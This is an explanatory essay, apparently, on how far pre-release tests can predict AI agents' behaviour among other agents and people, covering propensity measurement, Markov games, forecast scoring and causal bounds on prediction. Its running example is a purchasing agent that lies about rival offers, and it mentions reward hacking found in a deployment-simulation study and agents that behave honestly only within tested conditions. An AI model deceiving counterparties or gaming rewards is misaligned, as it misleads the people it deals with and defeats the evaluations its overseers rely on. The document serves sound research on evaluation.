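# Predicting how AI agents behave among other agents and people: what tests can and cannot show

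## What it means to predict an agent's behaviour from tests

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. Most agents that companies now use are built around a large language model (LLM). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government's industry department, describes how such an agent runs in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with the available tools, and the outcome becomes new input for the model. Developers test these agents before release. After release, the agents act alongside other agents and people in places such as marketplaces and shared codebases. An agent's counterparties are the agents and people whose actions affect its situation or results. Predicting an agent's behaviour from tests means using what it did with the counterparties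 that testers supplied to infer what it will do with those it meets later.

A firm might give an agent a budget and tell it to buy machine parts on an online market. The agent searches listings, writes to sellers, haggles and pays. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to what it does next. A policy can be random, so after the same exchange of messages, the agent might ask for a discount seven times in ten and accept the price the other three. An LLM agent's policy depends on its model, instructions, tools and memory together, so changing the standing instructions can change the policy even if the model stays the same.

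### Capability and propensity

Suppose the purchasing agent tells a seller that a rival has offered a lower price when none has. Testers could have instructed the agent to bluff and checked whether sellers believed it. This would measure a capability, which is what an agent can do when it tries. Or they could have given the agent an ordinary order, without mentioning bluffing, and counted its false claims over many negotiations. This would measure a propensity, which is how often an agent does something, in a stated range of situations, when it could do otherwise. An agent may bluff well when told to but never otherwise, or bluff often without convincing anyone.

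Capabilities and propensities also need different mathematical models. In the model that test designers borrow from educational measurement, the probability that a system succeeds at a task of difficulty b is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, a sets how sharply success depends on it, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the probability of success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that propensities need a different curve. They multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only when θ, which now measures the propensity, lies within a band. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with probability 0.5 and $500 with probability 0.01. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15, but a reckless system tries for the $500 and a timid one takes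 the $10. Similarly, a purchasing agent overpays if it is too willing to accept a first price, and fails to buy the parts it needs if it is too reluctant.

One clean demonstration establishes that an agent has a capability, but a propensity can be measured only over a specified range of situations. The claim that an agent lies in 3% of negotiations, for example, is incomplete without saying which negotiations and with whom. Reid and colleagues conclude that the less a deployer knows about operating conditions, the more evaluation has to fall back on capability. This is a loss because the deployer then learns only what could happen.

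A score can also leave out the behaviour that matters. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, define behaviour as the patterns of action that arise between an agent and its environment. They give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Testers who record only the price will rate the two as equals, so if the firm wants to know whether its agent will threaten people, somebody has to count the threats as well.

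### From one agent to several

The simplest mathematical picture of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. In the notation of Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, it consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R, a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a distribution over starting states. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return from state s is

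V(s; π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | s₀ = s ].

T and R do not depend on π. A purchasing agent that orders from a catalogue with posted prices nearly meets this condition, because the price of a bolt does not depend on how the agent buys it.

Haggling takes the example outside that picture. With n agents, the model becomes a Markov game (game theorists say "stochastic game"). Each agent i has its own actions Aᵢ and its own reward Rᵢ, and the transition rule now takes the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The return of agent i is

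Vᵢ(s; π₁, …, πₙ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | s₀ = s ],

where each component of aₜ comes from a different agent's policy. The formula looks almost the same, but its argument has grown from one policy to the whole list. There is no such thing as the return of π₁ by itself.

One round of bargaining is enough to see this, with invented figures. Honest haggling saves the firm $4 a part. A bluff saves $10 if the seller believes it and costs $6 if the seller checks and takes offence. The agent's policy is to bluff with probability 0.3, and the seller's policy is to check with probability q. The expected saving is

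0.3 × [10(1 − q) − 6q] + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 − 4.8q.

The same agent saves $5.80 a part among trusting sellers and $1.00 among sellers who always check. Whether bluffing pays also depends on the sellers, and the answer changes at q = 0.375.

What, then, do testers measure when they put an agent in front of simulated sellers? Garrido-Merchán gives an exact answer. If every other agent's policy stays fixed, agent i is back in a Markov decision process, with the transition rule

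Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ over a₋ᵢ of [ ∏ over j ≠ i of πⱼ(aⱼ | s) ] · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except i. In words: average over what the others would do, and treat the average as if it were nature. So a test with fixed counterparties is a perfectly sound measurement of the agent in one particular environment, and the counterparties' policies are part of that environment. Different sellers make a different environment, even if the website, the parts and the instructions are identical. If the sellers keep memories that the agent cannot see (a grudge over last month's bluff, say), those memories become hidden parts of the state.

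The effect can be large. Garrido-Merchán works through a small game in which two players alternate between two payoff tables and one player's gain is the other's loss. One fixed policy earns the first player 6.71 against a particular fixed opponent. The most that any policy can guarantee against an opponent who replies as well as possible is 4.74. If we extend the calculation to an opponent who makes the best reply to that same fixed policy, the return falls to −1.26. The 6.71 accurately records how the original pair performed, but a tester who saw only that figure would know almost nothing about the first player.

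*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) bases a general criticism of AI evaluation on this move from one model to the other. Unlike a benchmark, the people and systems in a market respond when an AI system improves.

A Markov game still assumes that somebody can write down the list of agents, their actions and the transition rule. In an open environment, nobody can do so in advance, because the participants, possible actions and rules are not fixed. Definitions of openness differ in emphasis. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) uses the term to mean that agents may come and go at any time without notice. *PLATO* (2026) adds that tasks can appear and vanish, and that the goals or capabilities of the agents already present can change. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes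 openness from unpredictability. A dice game is unpredictable but can be modelled completely, whereas an agent in an open environment meets things that no complete model of its task covers. Reid and colleagues focus on who can set rules, and call a place open if it has no central governing authority. The parts market is open in most of these ways. New sellers register every day, some of them are now agents, and next month one may offer a kind of contract that nobody had thought of when the tests ran.

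### A single act, a rate, an outcome

Someone at the firm might ask whether the agent will falsely tell a particular seller this afternoon that it has a rival offer. A single act like this is hard to predict. If the policy gives the false claim a probability of 0.3 at that point in the conversation, then 0.3 is the best possible forecast, even with full knowledge of the policy. Testers know much less than that, since the probability may depend on how the seller phrased the last message.

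Someone else might want to know in what share of next quarter's negotiations the agent will make a false claim. Over many cases the randomness of individual acts averages out. If testers watch 1,000 negotiations and count false claims in 30, they can estimate a rate of 3%, with a standard error of about half a percentage point. The choice of negotiations does not average out. Write D(h) for how often a situation h comes up, and π(lie | h) for the probability of a false claim in it. The rate is then

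r = Σₕ D(h) · π(lie | h),

and it depends on the world through D as much as it depends on the agent through π.

The firm, or more likely a regulator, might instead ask about the whole market, such as what parts will cost in a year and whether sellers will still believe a buyer who mentions a rival offer. Predicting these outcomes requires the full list of policies π₁, …, πₙ and knowledge of how those policies change. Suppose 500 buying agents each bluff about rival offers in 3% of negotiations. Sellers might keep believing such claims, or they might stop, in which case buyers with real rival offers would pay more. The 3% rate is consistent with both outcomes. Even a carefully measured rate for every participant would not be enough to predict which one occurs, because testers would have measured each participant against a set of counterparties that probably differs from the one in the market.

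### Induction and what it assumes

Each of these forecasts is an induction, an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. The formula for the rate implies that the rate in the tests will match the rate in use if the same situations come up equally often in both, or if the two differ only in ways that don't affect what the policy does. More loosely, the untested cases have to resemble the tested ones in the respects that the policy responds to.

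Suppose the seller was honest in 900 of the 1,000 test negotiations, and the agent made false claims in 9 of them (1%). In the other 100, the seller had lied first, and the agent made false claims in 21 (21%). The overall rate is 3%. If half the sellers on the real market lie first, the agent will make false claims in 11% of its negotiations, even though its policy is the same. Testers could correct their forecast once they learned the real mix of sellers, but only if they had recorded the rate for each kind of seller rather than just the overall 3%. Even then, they could not predict from these tests how the agent would behave with a kind of seller the tests left out.

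More testing narrows the gap between tested and untested cases, but it never removes the assumption that they are alike in the relevant respects, because each further test only adds another observed case. Cherep and colleagues recall David Hume's view that people never observe causes directly but infer them from the regular succession of events. An agent's dispositions must likewise be inferred from its observed behaviour. Deciding which respects are relevant is harder than it sounds, as a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds in the setting it is meant to inform.

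The assumption can still be reasonable. People who test software agents have advantages that researchers who study human behaviour lack. They can put the same agent into the same situation a thousand times, vary one detail, and then release the same policy they tested. D is usually the weak side. Reid and colleagues describe a reservation-booking agent that passes its evaluation on a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, it may be competing for scarce slots with dozens of agents from many providers.

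### Prediction evaluations and how to score them

A predictive evaluation is a test judged by how well its results forecast behaviour in settings it did not cover. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Chan builds on this idea and proposes a way to test the forecaster. (The proposal is his own and not the Centre's position.) An administrator runs a first set of tests on a model and gives the forecaster the results. The forecaster then predicts the results of a second, different set without being able to run it. A judge runs the second set and scores the predictions.

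In Chan's example, the forecaster is a developer that wants a licence, and the administrator is a regulator. The regulator builds a second set of tests with more varied inputs but the same category of task, describes it in detail, and asks the developer to predict whether the model will succeed on each test. If the developer gets close to 50% right, it has shown little understanding of how its own results generalise. The regulator could then demand more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

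Yes-or-no answers don't show how confident the forecaster was, though. If forecasters give probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. Suppose a developer forecasts, for five new test markets, whether the purchasing agent will make at least one false claim.

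| Test market | Forecast | Result | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who lie first | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Tight budget | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Long-standing supplier | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Sellers who are agents | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Posted prices only | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The squares add up to 0.79, so the score is 0.79 / 5 = 0.158. One confident miss accounts for four fifths of the total. Three of the five cases came out positive, so someone who ignored the content of the tests and predicted 0.6 each time would score 0.24. The developer did better than that, but on very few cases.

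A comparison of this kind is essential, and a little algebra shows why. If an event has true probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero when q = p, so a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) calls scoring rules with this property "proper". The forecaster cannot change the second term, which is tiny for rare events. If false claims turn up in 3% of negotiations, a forecaster who says 0.03 every time can expect a score of about 0.029, which looks very good even though the forecasts don't indicate which negotiations will go wrong. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts of prediction-market questions, so it compares every model with a base-rate forecast.

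OpenAI has come closest so far to a full-scale exercise with real deployment data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used automated graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the production figures, although they had revised their pipeline after the model's release. Forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of misbehaviour category and model release, most of them from retrospective analyses.

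A naive forecast that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but did not have a better average score. It did better where rates changed, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst miss was a form of reward hacking (earning reward in training without doing what the reward was for), which it put at 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the true figure was 35.2. A Brier score would barely reflect that error, since the squared difference between the two rates is about 0.0000001. Williams and colleagues scored by log-likelihood, which heavily penalises forecasts that are far too low.

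They also traced where the errors came from. Old conversations were a decent stand-in for new ones, and the largest errors came mainly from the simulated environment, such as tools that did not behave as they do in production. With a perfect copy of that environment, the worst remaining miss would have been a factor of about 2.5. In the terms used above, D carried over fairly well. But each forecast concerned a single next reply to a ChatGPT user, who was not negotiating with the model and had no time to adapt to it.

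A good score therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that this forecaster, given the first set of results, can predict how this agent will behave under the kind of changes that separate the first set of tests from the second. Chan takes it as evidence that the forecaster can use test results to make informed decisions, which seems fair. It is not evidence that the agent behaves well, since a developer who gives a 0.95 probability that the agent will lie gets an excellent score if it does. A bad score may be more useful, because someone who cannot predict a second round of laboratory tests probably cannot predict behaviour outside the laboratory either. Chan has his own doubts about the scheme, since it might be simpler to run more tests and skip the forecasting, and there is little point in scoring people individually if they all forecast about equally badly.

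The score also doesn't show how the agent would behave if conditions that were the same in both sets changed. If both sets use the same simulated sellers, the developer can predict every result correctly and still not know how the agent behaves with other kinds of sellers. To test that, the administrator would have to decide how new sellers should differ from those in the first set, then include them in the second.

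## Why past behaviour does not fix behaviour in a new setting

Suppose that every emerald examined so far was green. This looks like good evidence that all emeralds are green. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how much that inference takes for granted. For some chosen future time t, a thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is then grue as well as green, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two rules disagree about any emerald first examined after t, which should be green by one rule and blue by the other.

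Nobody expects blue emeralds, but it is hard to explain why not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) shows that whether "grue" or "green" refers to a date depends on the language we start from, so we can't reject "grue" on the ground that it refers to one. Let "bleen" be the reverse of "grue", meaning blue if examined before t, and otherwise green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so in their language "green" would refer to a date. The two languages are symmetrical, so we can't use grammar or meaning to tell which is the right one.

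A property is projectible if its observed instances give good reason to expect further instances. Conducting electricity is projectible for copper, since one piece that conducts is evidence about the next piece. Being a third son is not projectible for the men in a room. Goodman's test was entrenchment. People have based many predictions on "green" and hardly any on "grue", so they choose "green" when both fit the evidence. Entrenchment describes how people choose between predictions, and Goodman did not offer it as proof that they choose well.

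The riddle applies to agents almost unchanged. Suppose a purchasing agent makes no false claims about rival offers in any of its tests, and no test negotiation runs past 40 messages. This record fits a policy of never making such claims, but it also fits a policy of making none in the first 40 messages and always making one in the 41st. A policy determines what the agent does after every possible history of observations. The tests cover only some of those histories, so the record is consistent with any behaviour in the rest.

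Entrenchment helps less with agents than with emeralds. The 41st-message policy looks contrived to us, but our sense of what is contrived comes mostly from experience with people. If training rewarded an agent for closing deals before a message limit, the agent might well treat long negotiations as a separate kind of situation, and "honest" would then describe its behaviour in short ones only by accident.

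To predict anything, then, testers have to narrow down the policies they consider. One natural way is to assume that the agent is competent and pursues a known goal, which rules out most of the bizarre policies. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind (2025), works out exactly how much uncertainty remains under this assumption.

### World models and grounding

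They use structural causal models (SCMs), a formalism due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In an SCM, an equation determines each variable from other variables and from hidden factors. The hidden factors have a probability distribution, and the equations contain no loops. An intervention, written do(Z = 1), replaces the equation for Z with Z = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting Z to 1 can have different implications from observing that Z is 1. For example, patients with good blood pressure may be healthier because they exercise. Blood pressure and health would then be correlated even if a drug that changes blood pressure did nothing for health.

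*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) distinguishes three levels of causal information: what we would observe, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case had things gone differently. Complete information at a higher level determines the levels below it, but answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one (*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, 2026). *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises a 2022 proof by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues that observational data underdetermine the higher-level quantities for almost all structural causal models. If a new setting differs from the tests by an intervention that no tester made, the test record is at too low a level to predict what will happen there.

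Bellot and colleagues represent the real environment with one structural causal model (SCM) and the agent's internal world model with another. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under its internal model, where utility Y runs from 0 to 1. The agent "believes" a statement if the statement follows from that model. The internal model is a mathematical description that matches the agent's behaviour and need not correspond to anything inside the agent.

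An assumption called grounding links the two models. An agent is grounded in an environment if, for every decision it could take there, its internal model gives the same probabilities for all the variables as the environment does. This assumption is demanding, but Bellot and colleagues think it may be reasonable for an agent trained by reinforcement learning in that environment. Testers who have watched the agent there can work out which decision it prefers. In a new environment, its preference can also depend on beliefs that grounding does not determine.

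### When testers can rule a decision out

An agent is weakly predictable in a new setting if testers can rule out at least one decision because it is suboptimal in every internal model that fits the data. This guarantee is already valuable if the decision they rule out is the dangerous one. An agent is strongly predictable if testers can rule out all decisions but one. When there are only two options, weak and strong predictability are the same.

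Theorem 1 covers settings in which something fixes a group of variables Z at the value z. Let c be the context that the agent sees, and let P(z; d) be the probability that Z takes the value z of its own accord in the original environment when the agent takes decision d. Define

L(d) = E[Y | c, z; d] · P(c, z; d) / ( P(c, z; d) + 1 − P(z; d) )

H(e) = ( E[Y | c, z; e] · P(c, z; e) + 1 − P(z; e) ) / ( P(c, z; e) + 1 − P(z; e) ).

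A grounded agent is weakly predictable if and only if the lowest payoff it could expect from one decision is higher than the highest payoff it could expect from another. Testers can then rule out the second decision.

L(d) is the lowest utility that the agent could expect from d in the new setting. Its numerator counts only the utility observed when c and z occurred together, so it assumes that d would achieve nothing in the cases where Z had another value. H(e) is the highest utility that the agent could expect from e. The extra 1 − P(z; e) in its numerator assumes that e would succeed perfectly in all those unobserved cases. Fixing Z can change how often the context c occurs, and the denominators allow for this. Testers can therefore rule out e only if L(d) is greater than H(e).

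If there is no context to consider and the agent's decision does not affect Z, both denominators equal 1 and the condition becomes

P(z) · ( E[Y | z; d] − E[Y | z; e] ) > 1 − P(z).

The left side is the observed advantage of d, weighted by how often z occurred naturally. The right side is the share of cases in which z did not occur. If z was rare, prediction is therefore hopeless, even if d was far better every time z occurred.

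Because the condition is an "if and only if", the limit applies to any method of inference from the same data. Whenever the condition fails for every pair, Bellot and colleagues can construct two internal models that fit all the data but lead to opposite choices, so a better analysis of that data would not help. More varied data can help. Their Theorem 2 covers agents grounded in several environments, in each of which someone has fixed some of the variables in Z, and it gives bounds at least as tight as those from a single environment.

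### The medical example

An AI agent chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a patient. Y is 1 if the patient ends up healthy and 0 otherwise, and Z is the patient's blood pressure, also coded as 0 or 1. A hidden factor U stands for everything else about the patient and takes the values 1 to 5 with equal probability. The agent is grounded, so it correctly predicts how often each combination of blood pressure and health follows each treatment. A hospital now wants to use the agent for patients who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1.

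The table shows two internal models, A and B. Each pair of numbers gives the result with treatment 0, then with treatment 1.

| U | Natural Z | Result with natural Z (A and B) | Model A, Z fixed at 1 | Model B, Z fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
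| Share healthy | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The models make the same predictions without the second drug. With it, an agent with model A expects 80% of patients to do well on treatment 1 and 20% on treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 1. An agent with model B expects 40% to do well on treatment 1 and 80% on treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 0. The models differ only for patients with U equal to 2, 3 or 5. These patients naturally have Z = 0, so nobody has seen how either treatment works for them when Z is 1.

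To apply the theorem, we need the cases where Z was 1 naturally, which are 40% of the total. All of these patients did well on treatment 1, and half of them did well on treatment 0. Treatment 1 has an expected utility of at least 0.4, and treatment 0 has at most 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The agent's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which is its value in model B. Similarly, treatment 0 has at least 0.2 and treatment 1 has at most 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, so the preference for treatment 0 over treatment 1 could be as low as −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so testers cannot rule out either treatment. The data still narrow the range, because without them both bounds would be −1.

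If the success rates among patients with Z = 1 stayed at 100% and 50%, the bound for treatment 1 would be 1.5 · P(z) − 1. When P(z) exceeds two thirds, this bound is positive, and testers could be certain that the agent would choose treatment 1.

### Weaker assumptions

Real agents will not satisfy these assumptions exactly, so Bellot and colleagues also calculated bounds for cases where some of the assumptions fail. The table gives the lower bounds for the medical agent.

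| What testers can assume | Preference for treatment 1 is at least | Preference for treatment 0 is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding, Z fixed at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Approximate grounding | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Agent pursues a related goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Z = 1 becomes more common, cause unknown | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about Z changes, nothing else known | −1 | −1 |

Under approximate grounding, the agent's probability for any event can differ from the true one by up to 0.1 (the total variation distance). In the third row, the agent cares about its own idea of health, not the one testers measure. The testers can assume only that when their measure indicates health, the agent's does too with probability at least 0.9. If they knew nothing about how the two goals were related, both bounds would fall to −1.

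The fourth row concerns an older population in which 90% of patients have Z = 1, compared with 40% in the original data. Both the testers and the agent know the new figure but not what lies behind it, and the bounds apply to the patients with Z = 1. The last row is an instance of Theorem 3, which I find the most sobering result in the paper's terms for anyone who hopes to rely on test records alone: 

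if the agent knows that the mechanism behind Z has changed but not how, its preference can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, whatever the data were.

An agent may also not always choose the best option. If it reliably picks the better of two decisions only when their expected utilities differ by more than some threshold λ, then L(d) must exceed H(e) by more than λ.

Bellot and colleagues also show that an agent's behaviour puts useful bounds on how much harm the agent believes it causes. They count a decision as harmful to a person if that person would have done better under a default decision. Suppose the default treatment works for 90% of patients and the agent's choice works for 60%. A grounded agent must then believe that its choice harms at least 30% of patients (the difference between the two success rates) and at most 40% (all those for whom its choice fails).

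Perceived fairness is different. By the definition they adopt, an agent regards a decision as fair if it believes that a person would have had the same expected utility as a member of another group. If people in the original group have an average utility of 0.7, the believed difference can be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and always includes zero, so testers can never conclude that the agent means to be unfair, or that it is even close to fair. Harm is easier because it compares decisions, and the data cover every decision. Fairness compares values of a personal attribute that nobody has changed. (Behaviour does give bounds on a weaker notion, direct discrimination, which concerns the effect of changing the attribute while everything else stays fixed.)

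### Do the premises hold?

If testers stop assuming that an agent is competent, acts optimally or has a known goal, they only add to the models they must consider. Rejecting these assumptions therefore does not help anyone predict more, but it does weaken the positive results, in which testers rule something out.

Besides good training, grounding requires data that include every decision in every situation with positive probability. If a purchasing agent never bluffs in its tests, there is no data on what follows from a bluff. Bellot and colleagues also assume unlimited samples, so bounds calculated from a real test record would have added statistical error.

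Some theory supports attributing a world model to a competent agent. *General agents contain world models* (2025) cites a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. But finding a world model that fits an agent's behaviour is weak evidence that the agent has that model, because some combination of world model and utility function fits even an agent that acts purely at random.

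The assumption that agents act optimally fits language-model agents less well. An agent that bluffs in 30% of identical situations is not strictly maximising anything unless it is indifferent between bluffing and honesty. The theorems concern which decision an agent prefers, but a deployer often wants to know how often the agent will make it. Developers may also train an agent never to take certain harmful actions, whatever their expected utility. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that this would change the predictions. If the training works, it could make some of them easier.

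A more basic objection is that forecasters do not need certainty. The bounds cover every model that fits the data, including implausible ones, and give no probabilities. In the medical example, the results of two treatments are unknown for each of three kinds of patient, and there are 64 ways to fill in these six results. Treatment 1 is better in 42 of them, treatment 0 is better in 7, and the other 15 are ties. A forecaster who gave all 64 equal weight would estimate a probability of about 66% that the agent strictly prefers treatment 1, which is a usable forecast.

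But nothing in the data supports equal weights. Someone who thought the second drug interfered with treatment 1 would choose different weights, and could defend them just as well from the same record. This is Goodman's problem again, except that the choice is between weights on models rather than between words. The weights have to come from knowledge of something other than the recorded behaviour.

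### What training and internals can add

Developers do have such knowledge, because they know roughly how they trained the agent and can inspect its internal workings. In the medical example, they could predict the agent's choice if they learned that it treats blood pressure as unrelated to the hidden factors that affect health. The agent would then expect the second drug's patients to do as well as those whose Z was 1 naturally, with success rates of 100% and 50%, and would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that even a milder assumption, in which the link disappears only after taking some third variable into account, tightens the bounds. However, such an assumption is little help in predicting what the agent will do if it is true of the world but the agent has not learned it.

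Knowing how the agent was trained also helps. If it learned from patients whose blood pressure doctors had set at random, it has seen the effect of changing blood pressure, and testers can calculate its preference directly. It is therefore worth recording which features of the training environment somebody varied deliberately and which just happened to vary. For an agent built on a language model, the record will be incomplete, because the model also learned from a vast amount of text and nobody has a list of the causal beliefs it picked up there.

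Research on models' internals is encouraging but still some way from making such predictions possible. Bellot and colleagues cite work by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to predict legal moves in positions it had not seen. Othello has a 64-square board and known rules, so the researchers knew what to look for. To anticipate the medical agent's choice, researchers would have to find its internal predictions for patients that neither they nor the agent had encountered.

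Another approach is to collect a different kind of behaviour. *General agents contain world models* proposes recovering an agent's world model from its policy across many goals and using that model to debug the agent's behaviour. Testers could also ask the agent what it would do in the new setting. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis because they may not match what the agent does.

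General competence can make an agent easier to predict. If an agent chooses the better treatment however a patient's blood pressure changes, and doctors know from a trial which treatment is better, they can predict its choice without examining its internal workings. They still need to know the agent's goal, and they have to infer from cases already tried that its competence extends to the new one.

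### A new counterparty as a shift

A seller the agent has never met is another change in the environment. In the parts market from earlier, with the same invented figures, honest haggling saves $4 a part, while a bluff saves $10 if the seller believes it and costs $6 if the seller checks. The agent now meets a wholesaler and knows that the wholesaler's software checks every claim. In SCM terms, this is an intervention that sets checking to "yes".

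A competent agent might still bluff when sellers use software to check its claims. On a scale where a loss of $6 is 0 and a saving of $10 is 1, honest haggling scores 0.625. If only a share p of the test sellers checked, the agent can't know how the others would have responded had they checked too, so honesty could score as little as 0.625p and bluffing as much as 1 − p. Testers can therefore rule out bluffing only if p is above about 0.62. Below that, the agent might believe that the sellers who checked were the touchy ones, and that an easy-going seller whose software caught the bluff would lower the price anyway. If testers had instead switched checking on for a random half of the sellers, and the agent had learned from those negotiations, honesty would score 0.625 and bluffing 0, so testers could rule out bluffing.

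Random assignment works only for traits that testers thought to vary. If the agent can tell that a seller is a new kind but not what is new about it, Theorem 3 applies and testers cannot rule out anything. An agent that does not notice the difference is easier to predict. If the new seller's messages look just like those of familiar sellers, the agent will respond as it did in the tests, even if that is now a mistake.

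This analysis assumes that the wholesaler's way of dealing with buyers does not change. SCMs of this kind contain no feedback, and Bellot and colleagues warn that their bounds may be unreliable where feedback matters. Feedback would matter here if the wholesaler changed its checks in response to what the agent did.

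## Skills and dispositions that carry over between settings

The theorems of Bellot and colleagues allow for every internal model that fits an agent's record, so they leave much undetermined. People predict one another's behavior from far less evidence by attributing skills and traits to each other. Someone who knows that a colleague is good with numbers and short-tempered expects her to spot a wrong invoice and complain about it, even if he has never seen her handle one. Such predictions are right often enough to be useful, so some properties of individuals seem to carry over from observed cases to new ones.

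An agent has a disposition if it tends to do A in situations of kind S. A wine glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile, because it would probably break if somebody dropped it. Capabilities and propensities are both dispositions in this sense, but for a capability, S includes the condition that the agent is trying.

How much we can infer from a disposition depends on how wide a range of situations, S, it covers. The purchasing agent makes false claims in 1% of negotiations with honest sellers and 21% of those with sellers who lied first. "In negotiations, it seldom lies" is a poor guide to its behaviour because this S includes two kinds of situation that the agent treats differently. Its overall rate of false claims can be anywhere from 1% to 21%, depending on how many of the sellers lied first.

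Testers can define S more narrowly, but then they have less data for each kind of situation. If they split 1,000 negotiations evenly among 50 kinds, each kind gets 20. An agent that makes no false claims in 20 negotiations could still have a true rate of false claims of nearly 14%, since an agent with that rate would make none in 20 negotiations about one time in twenty. A disposition is most useful when S is wide enough to include untested cases and uniform enough that the agent treats them all alike.

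### Skills on general scales

Skills are easier to predict across settings than dispositions, because people can often rank tasks by difficulty. Someone who can do long division can almost certainly add. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues turned this idea into a forecasting method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), and also published the method in *Nature* in 2026.

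"General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power" provides scoring guides for 18 demands that a question can make. Eleven are general capabilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long it takes to work through. Each guide runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or more". GPT-4o used the guides to score 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and its scores agreed well with the consensus of five human raters on a sample.

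Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Unlike an average score, this number does not depend on the mix of questions. Llama-3.1-405B correctly answers 62% of the questions that mainly test natural science. If testers padded the set with copies of the hardest questions, its score would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3.

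Comparing abilities with demands can explain why a model scores very differently on two benchmarks that are both supposed to measure mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized model, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has demands of 2 and 1 on these scales, and the model gets 90.5% of the set right. Questions in OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad-level problems, have demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model gets 13.3% right.

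Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model to estimate the probability that it would answer a given question correctly. The predictor uses the question's 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two predictors that work from the question's text. One is a fine-tuned language model, and the other uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode how words are related. The usual measure for such predictors is the AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly a better chance of success than a randomly chosen question it failed. Guessing scores 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

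| Questions to forecast | Demand levels | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

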